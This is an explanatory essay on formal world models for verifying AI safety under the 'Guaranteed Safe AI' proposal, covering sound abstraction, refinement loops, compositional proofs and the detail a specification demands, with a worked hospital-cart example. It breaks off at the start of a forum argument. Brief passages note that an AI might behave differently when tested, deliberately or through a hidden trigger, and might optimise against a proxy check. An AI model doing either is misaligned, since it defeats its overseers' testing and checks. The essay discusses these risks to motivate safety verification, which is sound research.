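# Formal world models for verifying AI safety: how detailed, how uncertain, made by whom and readable by whom

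## What a world model does in a safety proof

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs change the part of the world that matters for safety. People who verify hardware and software have long written such models, usually small ones. To check a device driver, for example, they model the operating system around it. The 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, gave the idea a larger role. It proposed that AI systems in safety-critical work should come with quantitative guarantees, each backed by a proof, and made the world model one of the three components each guarantee needs.

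*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* compares AI safety to civil engineering. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, a figure from the paper that co-author Nora Ammann repeats in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Today an engineer can calculate that a particular bridge has a very small chance of falling under a particular load. The paper aims for statements of that form about AI systems.

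### The three parts

Besides a world model, a safety proof needs a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of the others. The verifier is the procedure that shows, by proof or by a sound bound (a figure the true value cannot exceed), that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

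Ammann describes the world model, specification and verifier together as a gate. The AI proposes an action or a policy (a rule that picks an action for every situation). The verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow and compares that with the specification. The proposal goes through to the real world only if the chance of a violation is below an agreed threshold.

The AI that makes the proposals can be of any kind, including a neural network that nobody understands. Such a network may well have some internal representation of the world, but the formal world model is separate and sits outside the AI, where people can inspect it.

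Formal verification has an older notation that fits the scheme well. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes it as

$$E, M \models P$$

which reads: in environment *E*, system *M* satisfies property *P*. For a self-driving car, *M* is the car with its vision network, *P* is a safety property, and *E* covers traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. Verifiers write *E* down, Wing explains, to make their assumptions about the environment explicit. In the 2024 scheme *E* is the world model, *P* is the safety specification, and the verifier's job is to establish the symbol between them.

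### A delivery cart

In an invented example, a hospital runs an automatic cart that carries linen and medicines along its corridors. The cart travels at 2 m/s, a little faster than a brisk walk, so it moves 0.5 m in each quarter-second time step. On each run it passes 10 crossings where people may step out of side corridors. The safety specification limits the probability of a collision with a person to 0.0005 per run.

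That allows one collision in 2,000 runs, or about one every ten days in a hospital with 200 runs a day. A real hospital would presumably ask for a lower rate, but this one is easy to calculate with. A neural network reads the cart's camera and sends commands to the motor and brakes.

### From inputs to outcomes

Without a world model, a verifier could still prove statements about the network's inputs and outputs, such as "for every camera image in this set, the network sends the brake command", because the network's weights are enough to settle them. But without a description of the corridor, nobody could even state "the cart does not hit anyone" in a form that a proof could establish. Whether the cart stops in time depends on the load, the grip of the floor and how fast the person is walking, and the weights contain none of this information. Somebody also has to specify which camera images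 a person at a crossing can produce.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) considered computers that might control nuclear weapons. He argued that because human behaviour is hard to formalise, designers are tempted to specify only what the machine does internally, for instance that it raises a certain line by 3 volts. But people care that the machine launches a missile only if the attack is real.

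We can also estimate outcomes without a model by running the cart and counting collisions. If the true collision rate were 0.0005, 6,000 runs with no collision would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so 6,000 clean runs are decent evidence that the rate is lower. This is feasible for a cart and may be sensible. But the evidence applies to later runs only if they resemble the tested ones, which is an unwritten assumption about the world. Ammann gives two reasons to distrust that assumption for powerful AI. A system might behave differently under test, deliberately or because of a hidden trigger. A system with large effects will also push the world into conditions that no test covered. The cart would have a mild version of the second problem if nurses came to trust it and stopped looking before they stepped out.

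### States and transitions

The standard mathematical form for a model of this kind is the Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches it with a children's board game, which the players win by picking all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Each round they throw a die. If it shows a type of fruit, they pick one piece of that type, if any is left. If it shows a basket, they pick whichever fruit they like. If it shows the raven, the raven moves a step closer.

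A *state* is everything the model records about the world at one moment. In this game, that is how much fruit is left on each tree, how far the raven still has to go and what the die shows. Volk and colleagues leave out the number of players and the contents of the basket, since neither affects who wins. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A smaller version of the game with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, while the full game has around 22,500.

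The calculation itself is less forbidding than the name. Take the cut-down game when one cherry is left and the raven is one step away. The die has four equally likely faces. Cherry wins and so does basket, the raven face loses, and apple changes nothing because the apples are gone. If *p* is the probability of winning from here, then

$$p = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac23 .$$

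A probabilistic model checker, the software that does this work, solves one such equation for every state. Where a state offers a choice of actions, a safety question calls for the worst one. Write *V*(*s*) for the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state from state *s*, and *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

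with *V* equal to 1 in the bad states and 0 wherever the bad states are out of reach. The checker compares *V* at the starting state with the limit in the specification.

For the cart, the state would include its position and speed and the positions of people nearby. The cart's possible actions would be to speed up, keep its speed or brake, and each transition would cover a quarter of a second. Once the network's policy has fixed the cart's actions, chance alone determines what happens next in the model, unless the model also leaves some of the walkers' choices open without giving them probabilities, which verification researchers call nondeterminism. There is some precedent for modelling a robot's surroundings this way. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* mentions a model of a domestic assistant robot's environment built for PRISM, another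 probabilistic model checker, but also reports that the physical environment had received limited attention in the literature.

### Safe if the model is right

The answer of 2/3 is correct for a fair die. If the die is loaded so that the raven comes up 40 per cent of the time and each other face 20 per cent, the players' chance from the same position drops to 1/2. The earlier calculation contains no mistake, so rechecking it would not reveal that the die is loaded. Likewise, every guarantee of this kind establishes only that the system is safe, to the stated degree, if the model is right.

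Smith's own example is the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a correctness proof would not have prevented such accidents, because it concerns only how a program relates to a model. Logic has a precise theory of that relation, but he argued that it has no such theory of how the model relates to the world. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes the same complaint in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

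Conditional guarantees can still be valuable, as seL4, one of the best-known pieces of verified software, shows. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code. Its developers publish the proof's conditions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the hardware behaves as their formal model predicts, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM chips) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. Their proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. They know this assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

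The developers defend the list by arguing that a sceptic can now examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Ammann similarly argues that outsiders can point to a written assumption in a world model and dispute it, which they cannot do with assumptions hidden in a black box.

That defence works best when the model is small and its subject is well understood. It suits a documented chip better than a hospital corridor, which has no documentation and where people are part of the environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling first among five challenges for the field, and contrasts AI systems with the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is well defined. Conditional guarantees have proved useful in software, but it is much less clear whether anyone can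 write down the condition for messier parts of the world.

### Six levels of world model

The 2024 paper sorts the ways of supplying a world model into levels from 0 to 5. The scale below uses the cart as the example for every level.

| Level | What serves as the world model | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit | The hospital counts 6,000 clean runs and puts the cart into service |
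| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network, trained on corridor video, generates what might happen at a crossing |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models of what influences what, and with what probability), which people test against models of their own | A learning system proposes thousands of small models of how people enter crossings; engineers check that it gives enough weight to published models of walking speed |
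| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full | Safety engineers and ward staff go line by line through a model of walkers, brakes and floor |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, so that safety proved on them carries over | A simple braking model comes with a proof that it allows every stopping distance that physics allows |
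| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | The control software never sends a speed command above 2 m/s, whatever the sensors deliver |

The authors rank the levels by how much safety each would give if achieved, not by how hard each is to achieve. Ammann describes the trade-off between rigour and tractability as inherent in the scale. The ranking does not imply that every Level 3 model is better than every Level 1 model, because an audited model with a bad mistake in it could easily serve the hospital worse than a good simulator. For the upper levels, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees, such as sound abstractions of physical laws, among its research directions and calls them "challenging to construct".

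Level 5 looks odd at the top of the scale because, like Level 0, it has no world model. The difference is that a Level 0 claim rests on assumptions about the world that nobody has stated, while a Level 5 claim is supposed to need none. The seL4 proofs come close to Level 5 for certain properties. For instance, they imply that the kernel is free of buffer overflows, a common error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. They do so without describing what the computer is for, though they still rely on assumptions about the hardware. Level 5 has a serious limitation, which is that it suits claims about the system itself far better than claims about what happens around it. "The cart never hits anyone" is false in some possible world, such as one with an oiled floor. The speed limit in the table holds in every such world, but it is again a claim about outputs, and a cart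 that obeys it can still run somebody over.

A limit on collisions therefore needs a model of the corridor, and three questions about that model are open. The first is how much detail it needs. It can leave out the colour of the walls and perhaps the weight of the linen, but without the speed of the walkers it may support no useful claim about collisions. The second is how to represent uncertainty when nobody knows the odds of an event, such as a child running out of a ward. The model could give the event a single probability or a range of probabilities, or it could treat the event only as possible, in which case the proof has to cover it. The third is who makes the model, engineers or a learning system, and who, if anyone, must be able to read it.

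## When a simpler model still proves something true

Every model of the hospital corridor leaves something out, so the engineers need a way to tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one. Verification researchers do this by comparing two models of the same system: a detailed one, often too large to check in full, and a simpler one that merges many detailed states into one. The simpler model is a *sound abstraction* if it allows every behaviour that the detailed model allows. It usually allows other behaviours too, which makes it an *over-approximation*. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want a world model to cover every effect that bears on the safety specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects. Over-approximation helps because a proof that all the simpler model's behaviours are safe also covers every behaviour of the detailed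 model.

### Matching every step

Leave probability aside for the moment. A detailed model then consists of states, a choice of starting states, and a list of which states can follow which. The abstract model has the same ingredients but fewer states, and a relation *R* links each detailed state to the abstract state or states that stand for it. The abstraction is sound if three conditions hold:

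1. *R* links every detailed starting state to an abstract starting state.
2. Whenever *R* links *x* to *p* and the detailed model has a step from *x* to *x′*, the abstract model has a step from *p* to some *p′* that *R* links to *x′*.
3. *R* links bad detailed states only to bad abstract states.

Suppose a run of the detailed model ended in a collision. Condition 1 gives an abstract state for the start of the run, and condition 2 gives an abstract step for each detailed step. By condition 3, the resulting abstract run ends in a bad state. So if a checker has shown that no abstract run reaches a bad state, no detailed run does either.

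For the delivery cart, suppose the neural network can take up to a second to detect a person. The engineers want to show that a cart that keeps driving at 2 m/s does not enter the next crossing during that second. They divide the corridor into 1 m cells. The cart is somewhere in cell 0, and the crossing is cell 3. In a quarter-second step the cart moves 0.5 m, so it either stays in the same cell or enters the next one, depending on where in the cell it was. The cell number alone does not determine which happens, so the abstract model has to allow both.

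This model is sound but too coarse for the engineers to prove the claim. It allows a move to the next cell at every step, so after four steps the cart could be anywhere from cell 0 to cell 4. The claim is still true, because the real cart has moved only 2 m by then and is short of the crossing even if it began at the far end of cell 0.

With 0.5 m cells, the cart moves exactly one cell forward at each step. It starts in the first or second cell, so after four steps it is in the fifth or sixth, and the crossing begins at the seventh. The proof succeeds, but the model needs twice as many cells. The coarsest possible model has a single state in which anything can happen, including collisions. It is a sound abstraction of any corridor, but it can't be used to prove that any corridor is safe.

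Suppose the cart needs 0.5 m to stop on a dry floor and 2 m on a wet one. If an engineer simplifies the model differently, by leaving out wet floors, the cart in the model always stops within 0.5 m. The engineer can then prove that braking 1 m before a person is soon enough, but this is false when the floor is wet. The model violates condition 2 because no abstract step matches the step in which the cart skids.

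The engineer could have dropped the state of the floor and kept the model sound by letting the braking cart stop at any distance up to 2 m. That model is too pessimistic about stopping distances on dry days, but it includes the skid.

However, soundness is a relation between two models. If the detailed model also omits wet floors, the 0.5 m model may be a sound abstraction of it even though the real cart will skid on a wet floor.

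### Adding probabilities

The world models in the 2024 proposal usually involve chance, so the definition has to cover probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give one in a footnote:

$$f : X \to \Delta X,\qquad a : X \to \mathcal{P}A,\qquad g : A \to \Delta A,\qquad f \circ a \preceq a \circ g .$$

*X* is the set of detailed states and Δ*X* is the set of probability distributions over them, so *f* gives the probabilities of the next state from each detailed state. *A* is the set of abstract states, and *g* does the same for them. 𝒫*A* is the set of all sets of abstract states, and *a*(*x*) is the set of those that stand for *x*, so *a* corresponds to *R*. The small circle means "followed by", reading from left to right (the reverse of the usual convention). The curved sign ⪯ means, roughly, "is covered by". So anything that can result from taking a detailed step and then abstracting must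 be covered by what can result from abstracting first and then taking an abstract step.

The formula's "*f* followed by *a*" is not yet defined, because *f* produces a distribution and *a* accepts only single states. To define it, we have to extend the relation from states to distributions.

Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, use an extension that compares the probabilities of sets. In the notation above, let *S* be any set of detailed states and *a*(*S*) the set of all abstract states that stand for some member of *S*. A distribution ν over abstract states covers a distribution μ over detailed states if

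$$\mu(S) \le \nu(a(S)) \quad\text{for every } S .$$

An equivalent condition is that we can divide the probability of each detailed state among the abstract states that stand for it so that the abstract states' totals equal ν. The abstraction is sound if *g*(*p*) covers *f*(*x*) whenever *p* stands for *x*, with starting states and bad states handled as before.

For example, suppose that a cart braking for a person slides into the crossing with probability 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one, and that the abstract model has a single "braking" state for both. If the engineers use the average, 0.02, the model is unsound, because the outcome *S* ("slid") has probability 0.03 on a wet floor and the model gives it only 0.02.

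Changing the probability of a slide to 0.03 also fails if each abstract outcome stands only for the detailed outcome of the same name. On a dry floor the cart stops in time with probability 0.99, but the abstract model now gives that outcome only 0.97. The engineers can fix this by letting the abstract outcome "slid" stand for a safe stop as well as a slide, which is possible because *a* assigns a set of abstract states to each detailed state and not just one. Alternatively, they can give the braking state both distributions and leave open which one applies. Chadha and Viswanathan do this by having each abstract state inherit the transitions of every detailed state merged into it, so the checker has to allow for the worst case.

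The cart's 1 m cells need the same treatment. A cart at 0.2 m will certainly stay in its cell for the next step and one at 0.7 m will certainly leave, so no single distribution over cells matches both. A model that merges states will therefore often contain nondeterminism even where the detailed model had none.

### Which claims carry over

A proof that nothing bad ever happens carries over from the abstract model to the detailed one. So does an upper limit on the probability of something bad, such as the cart's 0.0005 per run. Chadha and Viswanathan prove this for a family of safety formulas about Markov decision processes.

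Proving that something good remains possible in the abstract model does not prove it for the detailed model. Suppose the hospital also wants to know that recovery is always possible, meaning that from every situation the cart can get into, some course of events gets it moving again. The detailed model distinguishes a cart that has stopped for a person from one that has stopped with a jammed wheel. The abstract model has a single "stopped" state, with a step to "moving" because carts that stop for people do start again. Recovery is therefore always possible in the abstract model, but in the detailed model the cart with the jammed wheel never moves again.

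The extra behaviours of an over-approximation are therefore a nuisance when engineers want to prove safety, but dangerous when they want to prove that a way out exists. Possibility claims do carry over from the detailed system to the abstract one. Chadha and Viswanathan showed that if the detailed system can reach a goal with more than a given probability, so can the abstract one, but this is little help to someone who can only check the abstract one.

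*When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) describes the transferable claims for models without probabilities as the class ACTL\*, which consists essentially of claims about all runs. "The cart always reaches the ward eventually" belongs to this class, so a proof of it would carry over to the detailed model, provided no run of that model breaks off. But the model with 1 m cells allows the cart to stay in cell 0 forever, so no such proof exists there.

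For possibility claims to carry over as well, every abstract step must also have a match in the detailed model. Verification researchers call this two-way match a *bisimulation*. The probabilistic definition replaces the inequality with an equality, so merged states must have the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. The 0.5 m cells meet this condition because the cart moves to the next cell from any point in a cell. Claims about which cell the cart is in therefore hold for both models or for neither. The cell size matched the cart's step partly by luck, and for most systems a two-way match leaves far more states than a one-way match.

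### Refining a model that is too coarse

Choosing the level of detail by hand is awkward because a model that is too coarse fails to verify the claim and one that is too fine has too many states to check. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates the choice. *Bottoms Up for CHCs* (2024) describes it as a loop between an abstractor, which builds and searches the abstract model, and a refiner, which handles any error the search finds.

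For the cart, the loop can begin with the 1 m cells. The abstractor searches for a run that reaches cell 3 within four steps and finds one through cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. The refiner then checks whether a real cart could make that run. To enter cell 1 on the first step, the cart must start at 0.5 m or beyond, and it then lands between 1 m and 1.5 m. To enter cell 2 on the next step, it would have to be at 1.5 m or beyond. No position meets both requirements, so the run is a *spurious counterexample*, a product of the merging.

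The refiner removes the run by splitting cell 1 at 1.5 m. A cart arriving from cell 0 now lands in the first half of cell 1 and needs another step to cross the second half. The abstractor searches again and finds a run that reaches the crossing on the fourth step by passing through cell 2 too quickly. That run is spurious for the same reason, so the refiner splits cell 2 at 2.5 m. On the third search the shortest run into the crossing takes five steps, which proves the claim. Cell 0 was never split, because the proof does not depend on where in that cell the cart began.

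If the engineers had asked about five steps, the same search would have found a real counterexample. A cart that starts at 0.7 m is at 3.2 m after five steps, which is inside the crossing. When the loop finds a real counterexample, it stops and reports the run as an error.

Programs that check software often begin with even less. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes starting with no predicates (statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the cart is past 1.5 m") and adding some as spurious counterexamples appear. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers have also trained neural networks to produce abstractions, in some cases with a measurable error.

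*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves that, for the systems it covers, the loop will eventually find any real error if it always takes the shortest counterexample first. If the system is safe, however, the loop may go on splitting states indefinitely.

Probabilities make the loop harder to build, because a single run may not be enough to show that the probability of a collision exceeds 0.0005. Each run that ends in a collision may be very unlikely, so it may take a large set of them to show this. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 in each round, and a specification allows at most a 0.99 probability that it ever fails. The machine violates the specification because it is certain to fail eventually. But showing the violation takes at least 459 separate runs (failure in round 1, failure in round 2 and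 so on), because the probabilities of fewer runs don't add up to more than 0.99.

Chadha and Viswanathan analyse a chain of this type and conclude that sets of runs are inadequate as counterexamples. They instead use a small Markov decision process that breaks the limit and whose behaviours the abstract model allows. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, they give an efficient algorithm for finding one with no superfluous parts.

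### Putting a proof together from parts

Refinement still works on one large model of the whole system. Three components with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states. Amir Pnueli's *assume-guarantee reasoning*, from the 1980s, lets engineers check the components separately. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and the guarantee has to hold only while the assumption does.

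Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, start from a component with no randomness. If its state is *s* and its input is *i*, its next state is *u*(*s*, *i*) and its output is *v*(*s*). Let φ pick out the safe states, α the inputs that satisfy the assumption and γ the outputs that satisfy the guarantee. The component passes if

$$\varphi(s)\land\alpha(i)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

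In words, an acceptable input takes a safe state to another safe state, and a safe state produces an output that satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose the cart has a speed governor connected to a brake unit. The governor guarantees a speed of at most 2 m/s, assuming its wheel sensor works. The brake unit guarantees a stop within 2.5 m, assuming the speed is at most 2.2 m/s. To join the two proofs, the engineers check that the governor's guarantee implies the brake unit's assumption, which it does because 2 is less than 2.2. The combined system then guarantees a stop within 2.5 m, still assuming the wheel sensor works. If the hospital later fits a governor that allows 2.5 m/s, this check fails, and the engineers can find that out without reopening the proof about the brakes.

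Capucci and Myers prove a general rule of this form: if the components and the wiring between them are certified, so is the whole system. The rule also covers components that feed each other in a loop. It avoids circular reasoning because each output depends only on the component's present state, so the guarantees that hold at one step establish the assumptions for the next. They also prove that a certificate for a coarse-grained model carries over to the detailed model behind it, which is another use of sound abstraction. Together, the rules let engineers simplify each component separately, verify the simple versions and connect the results.

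Their main new case is continuous motion, where the usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*. It gives each state a number that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley. If the number always falls, the system settles at the desired state, and engineers can show this without solving the equations of motion.

For the cart, let *e* be the error in its speed and *d* a disturbance such as a slope, and suppose that in suitable units the error changes at the rate −*e* + *d*. With *e*² as the Lyapunov function,

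$$\frac{d}{dt}e^2 = -2e^2 + 2ed \le -e^2 + d^2 .$$

So *e*² falls whenever it is larger than *d*². If the disturbance stays below 0.1, the speed error ends up at 0.1 or less.

Next, let the speed error disturb a second quantity, the error *h* in the cart's distance from the wall, so that *h* changes at the rate −*h* + *ce*. The same calculation for *h*², added to the previous one, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(e^2+h^2) \le -(1-c^2)\,e^2 - h^2 + d^2 .$$

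The connection uses up a share *c*² of the speed error's decay. With *c* = 0.5, three quarters of the decay remains and the combined certificate is valid. With *c* = 1, none remains, and this certificate no longer shows that both errors settle, even though the cart does settle. Capucci and Myers track these shares and call them *slack*. Slacks add up as components are joined, so the combined certificate for a long chain can fail even when every link is fine.

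The paper is theoretical and received funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British body where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 proposal appeared. The paper's rules cover claims that a system stays in safe states or settles near a desired one. Capucci and Myers leave more general claims, and software that applies the rules, to future work.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that two short proofs are much easier to find than one long one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. If finding a proof of length *n* means searching 2ⁿ candidates, finding two proofs of length 20 means searching about 2 million candidates, while finding a single proof of length 40 means searching about a trillion. The saving depends on somebody finding a good place to divide the problem.

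For physical systems with learned components, there may be little choice but to use a simpler model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that a faithful model of the complete system is generally intractable to build and verify. It also warns that contracts between components are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve meaning. For example, the cart's vision system might report a person's distance from the camera, while the brake unit is designed to use the distance from the front bumper, which is 0.4 m further forward. Both components satisfy their written contracts, but the cart stops 0.4 m too far forward.

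### Starting from physics

All of these methods start from a detailed model, and Tegmark and Omohundro would base that model on physics. They argue that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation. They ask other researchers to bound the error of that approximation and turn the bound into practical limits on behaviour, which is harder because errors in each step can build up over a run. They suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use.

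The structure of the idea is sound, because sound abstractions stack. If one model soundly abstracts a second, and the second soundly abstracts a third, the first soundly abstracts the third. For the cart, the bottom layer would be the atoms of the tyres and the floor, the next would be a law of friction, and the top would be the stopping distance

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction. At 2 m/s, this comes to about 0.5 m for μ = 0.4 and 2 m for μ = 0.1. The step from atoms to friction is the hard one. The friction law in this formula is an empirical rule with known exceptions, so a proof would have to replace it with a range wide enough to contain them.

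The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objected to such proofs in general because they might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that current theories are, as far as anyone can tell, completely accurate within certain domains. For example, a new theory of quantum gravity will not change how a cart brakes. They add that the specification can require the system to stay inside those domains.

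The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it immense. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so nobody will check a molecular model of a corridor state by state. A proof can cover all those states at once, as a proof about all whole numbers does, but somebody still has to find it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining approximate models as modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. This seems plausible for a brake or a lock, with enough work. Tegmark and Omohundro go much further and claim that social systems, too, "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", but they offer no comparable chain of approximations for social systems.

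Even a perfect account of the laws of physics would not specify the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule whose toxicity to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose inferring such facts from data and treating whatever remains unknown conservatively.

The cart has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its stopping distance depends on what is on the floor. Soundness requires the abstract model to cover every possible starting state. If the engineers know only that the friction coefficient μ is between 0.05 and 0.4, the stopping distance could be anywhere from 0.5 m to 4 m, and the cart may have to crawl past every side corridor. They can narrow the range by measuring the floor, but the guarantee then depends on the measurements as well as on physics.

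## How much detail a given specification demands

Engineers need to measure the floor only if they want to prove something that depends on it. They can leave it out of a proof that the cart never receives a speed command above 2 m/s, but they need it for a proof about collisions. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and on where people will use the system, rather than asking for a complete model of the world.

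Their requirement amounts to a *relevance criterion*. The model must keep every distinction the specification uses and every way the system's permitted outputs can affect those distinctions. Engineers can drop the rest or keep it in a coarse, over-approximated form.

### Tracing the routes

Engineers can apply the criterion by working backwards from the specification. A collision depends on the positions of the cart and the people near it, which depend on speeds, brake commands and the grip of the floor. The grip depends on whether the floor is wet, which depends on when the cleaners came, which depends on the staff roster and eventually on the hospital's budget. Verification researchers call the set of variables reached this way the *cone of influence*. Engineers can delete any variable outside the cone without changing the answer, but the cone for a collision has no obvious end.

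Engineers can limit a model's detail by replacing a variable with the full range of values it could take. Anything that mattered only through that variable can then be left out. For example, if the model lets a braking cart stop at any distance up to 2 m, it doesn't need to include the cleaners' roster, even though the roster affects stopping distance. Replacing a variable this way over-approximates the system's behavior, so a safety proof about the model still applies to the real system. But the proof succeeds only if the specification holds across the whole range. In this example, it holds if the cart always starts braking at least 2 m before a person, but fails if people can step out closer than that.

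How much detail the model needs also depends on what the engineers assume and what they prove. The colour of the walls has no effect on how far a cart slides, but it may affect how quickly the neural network detects a nurse in a pale uniform. The engineers can ignore the walls if they assume that detection takes at most a second, but to prove it they need to model the walls, uniforms, lighting and camera.

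Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that a more abstract set of states can make a specification easier to write and a proof easier to find, but may make the predictions less accurate. "Collision" is simple to define in a model with positions and outlines, and very awkward to define in a model made of atoms. A coarser model can also need much less computation. Suppose a model tracks the cart along the corridor and two people across the floor. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cart positions and quadruples the number of positions for each person, so the number of joint states grows by a factor of 2 × 4 × 4 = 32.

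Leaving out detail can weaken the bound. In the earlier example, the braking cart slid into the crossing with probability 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one, so a model that omits the state of the floor has to use 0.03. If the floor is wet 10 per cent of the times the cart brakes, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.012. Both figures are valid upper limits, but if the specification allows 0.02, only the more detailed model can show that the cart meets it. However, that model also relies on the 10 per cent figure, which somebody has to defend. Adding detail often means adding assumptions, so it doesn't automatically make a guarantee more trustworthy.

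### A ladder of specifications

Some specifications demand far more detail than others. An easy case is the claim that a program terminates, meaning that it eventually stops. For example, a program that accepts a positive whole number up to a million and keeps halving it, rounding down, until it reaches 0 will stop within 20 halvings. The proof needs a model of what each instruction does and which inputs are permitted, but the model can omit the program's purpose and users. Skalse, one of the 2024 paper's two lead authors, gives termination as an example in an online discussion and points out that the proof needs no complete predictive model of the inputs.

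A somewhat harder claim is that a system never communicates outside one approved channel. The model must now include every part of the machine that can affect something outside it, including network ports, radios and shared memory. On a strict reading of "communicate", it must also include the timing of the machine's responses and the power it draws. The model can omit what the messages mean and who reads them. This keeps it manageable but limits the protection, because a person at the far end of the approved channel can copy a message and forward it anywhere without the system violating its specification.

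A DNA synthesiser makes DNA to order. To prove that it refuses every sequence on a list, engineers need a model that contains the list, the rule for matching orders against it, and the path from an order to the chemistry, to show that no order bypasses the check. The model needs almost no biology, because whoever compiled the list has already done that work. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets they take from Tegmark and Omohundro.

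But their own worked example needs a much more detailed world model. The system must reject any sequence that *could be used* to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, while accepting sequences that are good for human health. Because the specification excludes harmful sequences rather than listed ones, the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, which involves a large part of biology. In return, the guarantee covers dangerous sequences that nobody has thought to list.

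To prove that a drug candidate is not toxic, engineers would need a model of how the body absorbs the substance, breaks it down and reacts to it. The model would have to cover a stated range of doses and include both healthy people and people with weak kidneys. It could leave out the economy, the weather and most of what patients think. Skalse discusses the similar case of proving whether a chemical is harmful to ingest, and says that current tools cannot do this. Nobody has a detailed computational model of the human body, and he doubts that anyone could use one at a useful scale today, but he thinks AI tools could plausibly make it possible before too long. Over-approximation helps less here than it did with the floor, because a model that treated every substance with an unexplained effect on some cell as toxic would probably rule out most useful medicines.

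The hardest specification here is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. A common painkiller, for example, is fine for most people but dangerous for some with kidney disease. Advice to change jobs may turn out badly for reasons that appear years later. The chatbot produces only text, but that text can affect almost anything through the people who read it, so engineers could safely leave very little out of the model in advance. More detail would not settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

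The paper considers easier substitutes, such as requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs instead of a model of the world, and extracting beliefs from a black-box system is difficult. Another substitute is an easily checked proxy, such as a ban on naming drug doses. A proxy may work well until a capable system optimises against it and finds harmful advice that passes the check. On the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, one reader of Dalrymple and colleagues asked what specification would let a system radically change a person's ideas without driving them insane. The reader suspected that finding an acceptable specification would be about as hard as specifying everything people value.

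### Must the model be as capable as the AI?

The drug and chatbot examples suggest that if the model has to predict everything that matters to safety, it may have to be as good at prediction as the AI it checks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in the forum discussion of the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, and Skalse replied at length.

Greenblatt had in mind Dalrymple's own plan, which was more ambitious than the joint paper. Kolly and Segerie (2023) explain an early version of it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* ("davidad" is Dalrymple's online name). AI systems close to human ability would help to build a simulation of the world by extracting scientific knowledge from some 2 million papers, and people would train and verify another AI inside it. Dalrymple expected this to be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but to cost less than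 the Large Hadron Collider. Greenblatt thought that building an interpretable model as smart as the AI would very likely be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour.

His argument has roughly these steps:

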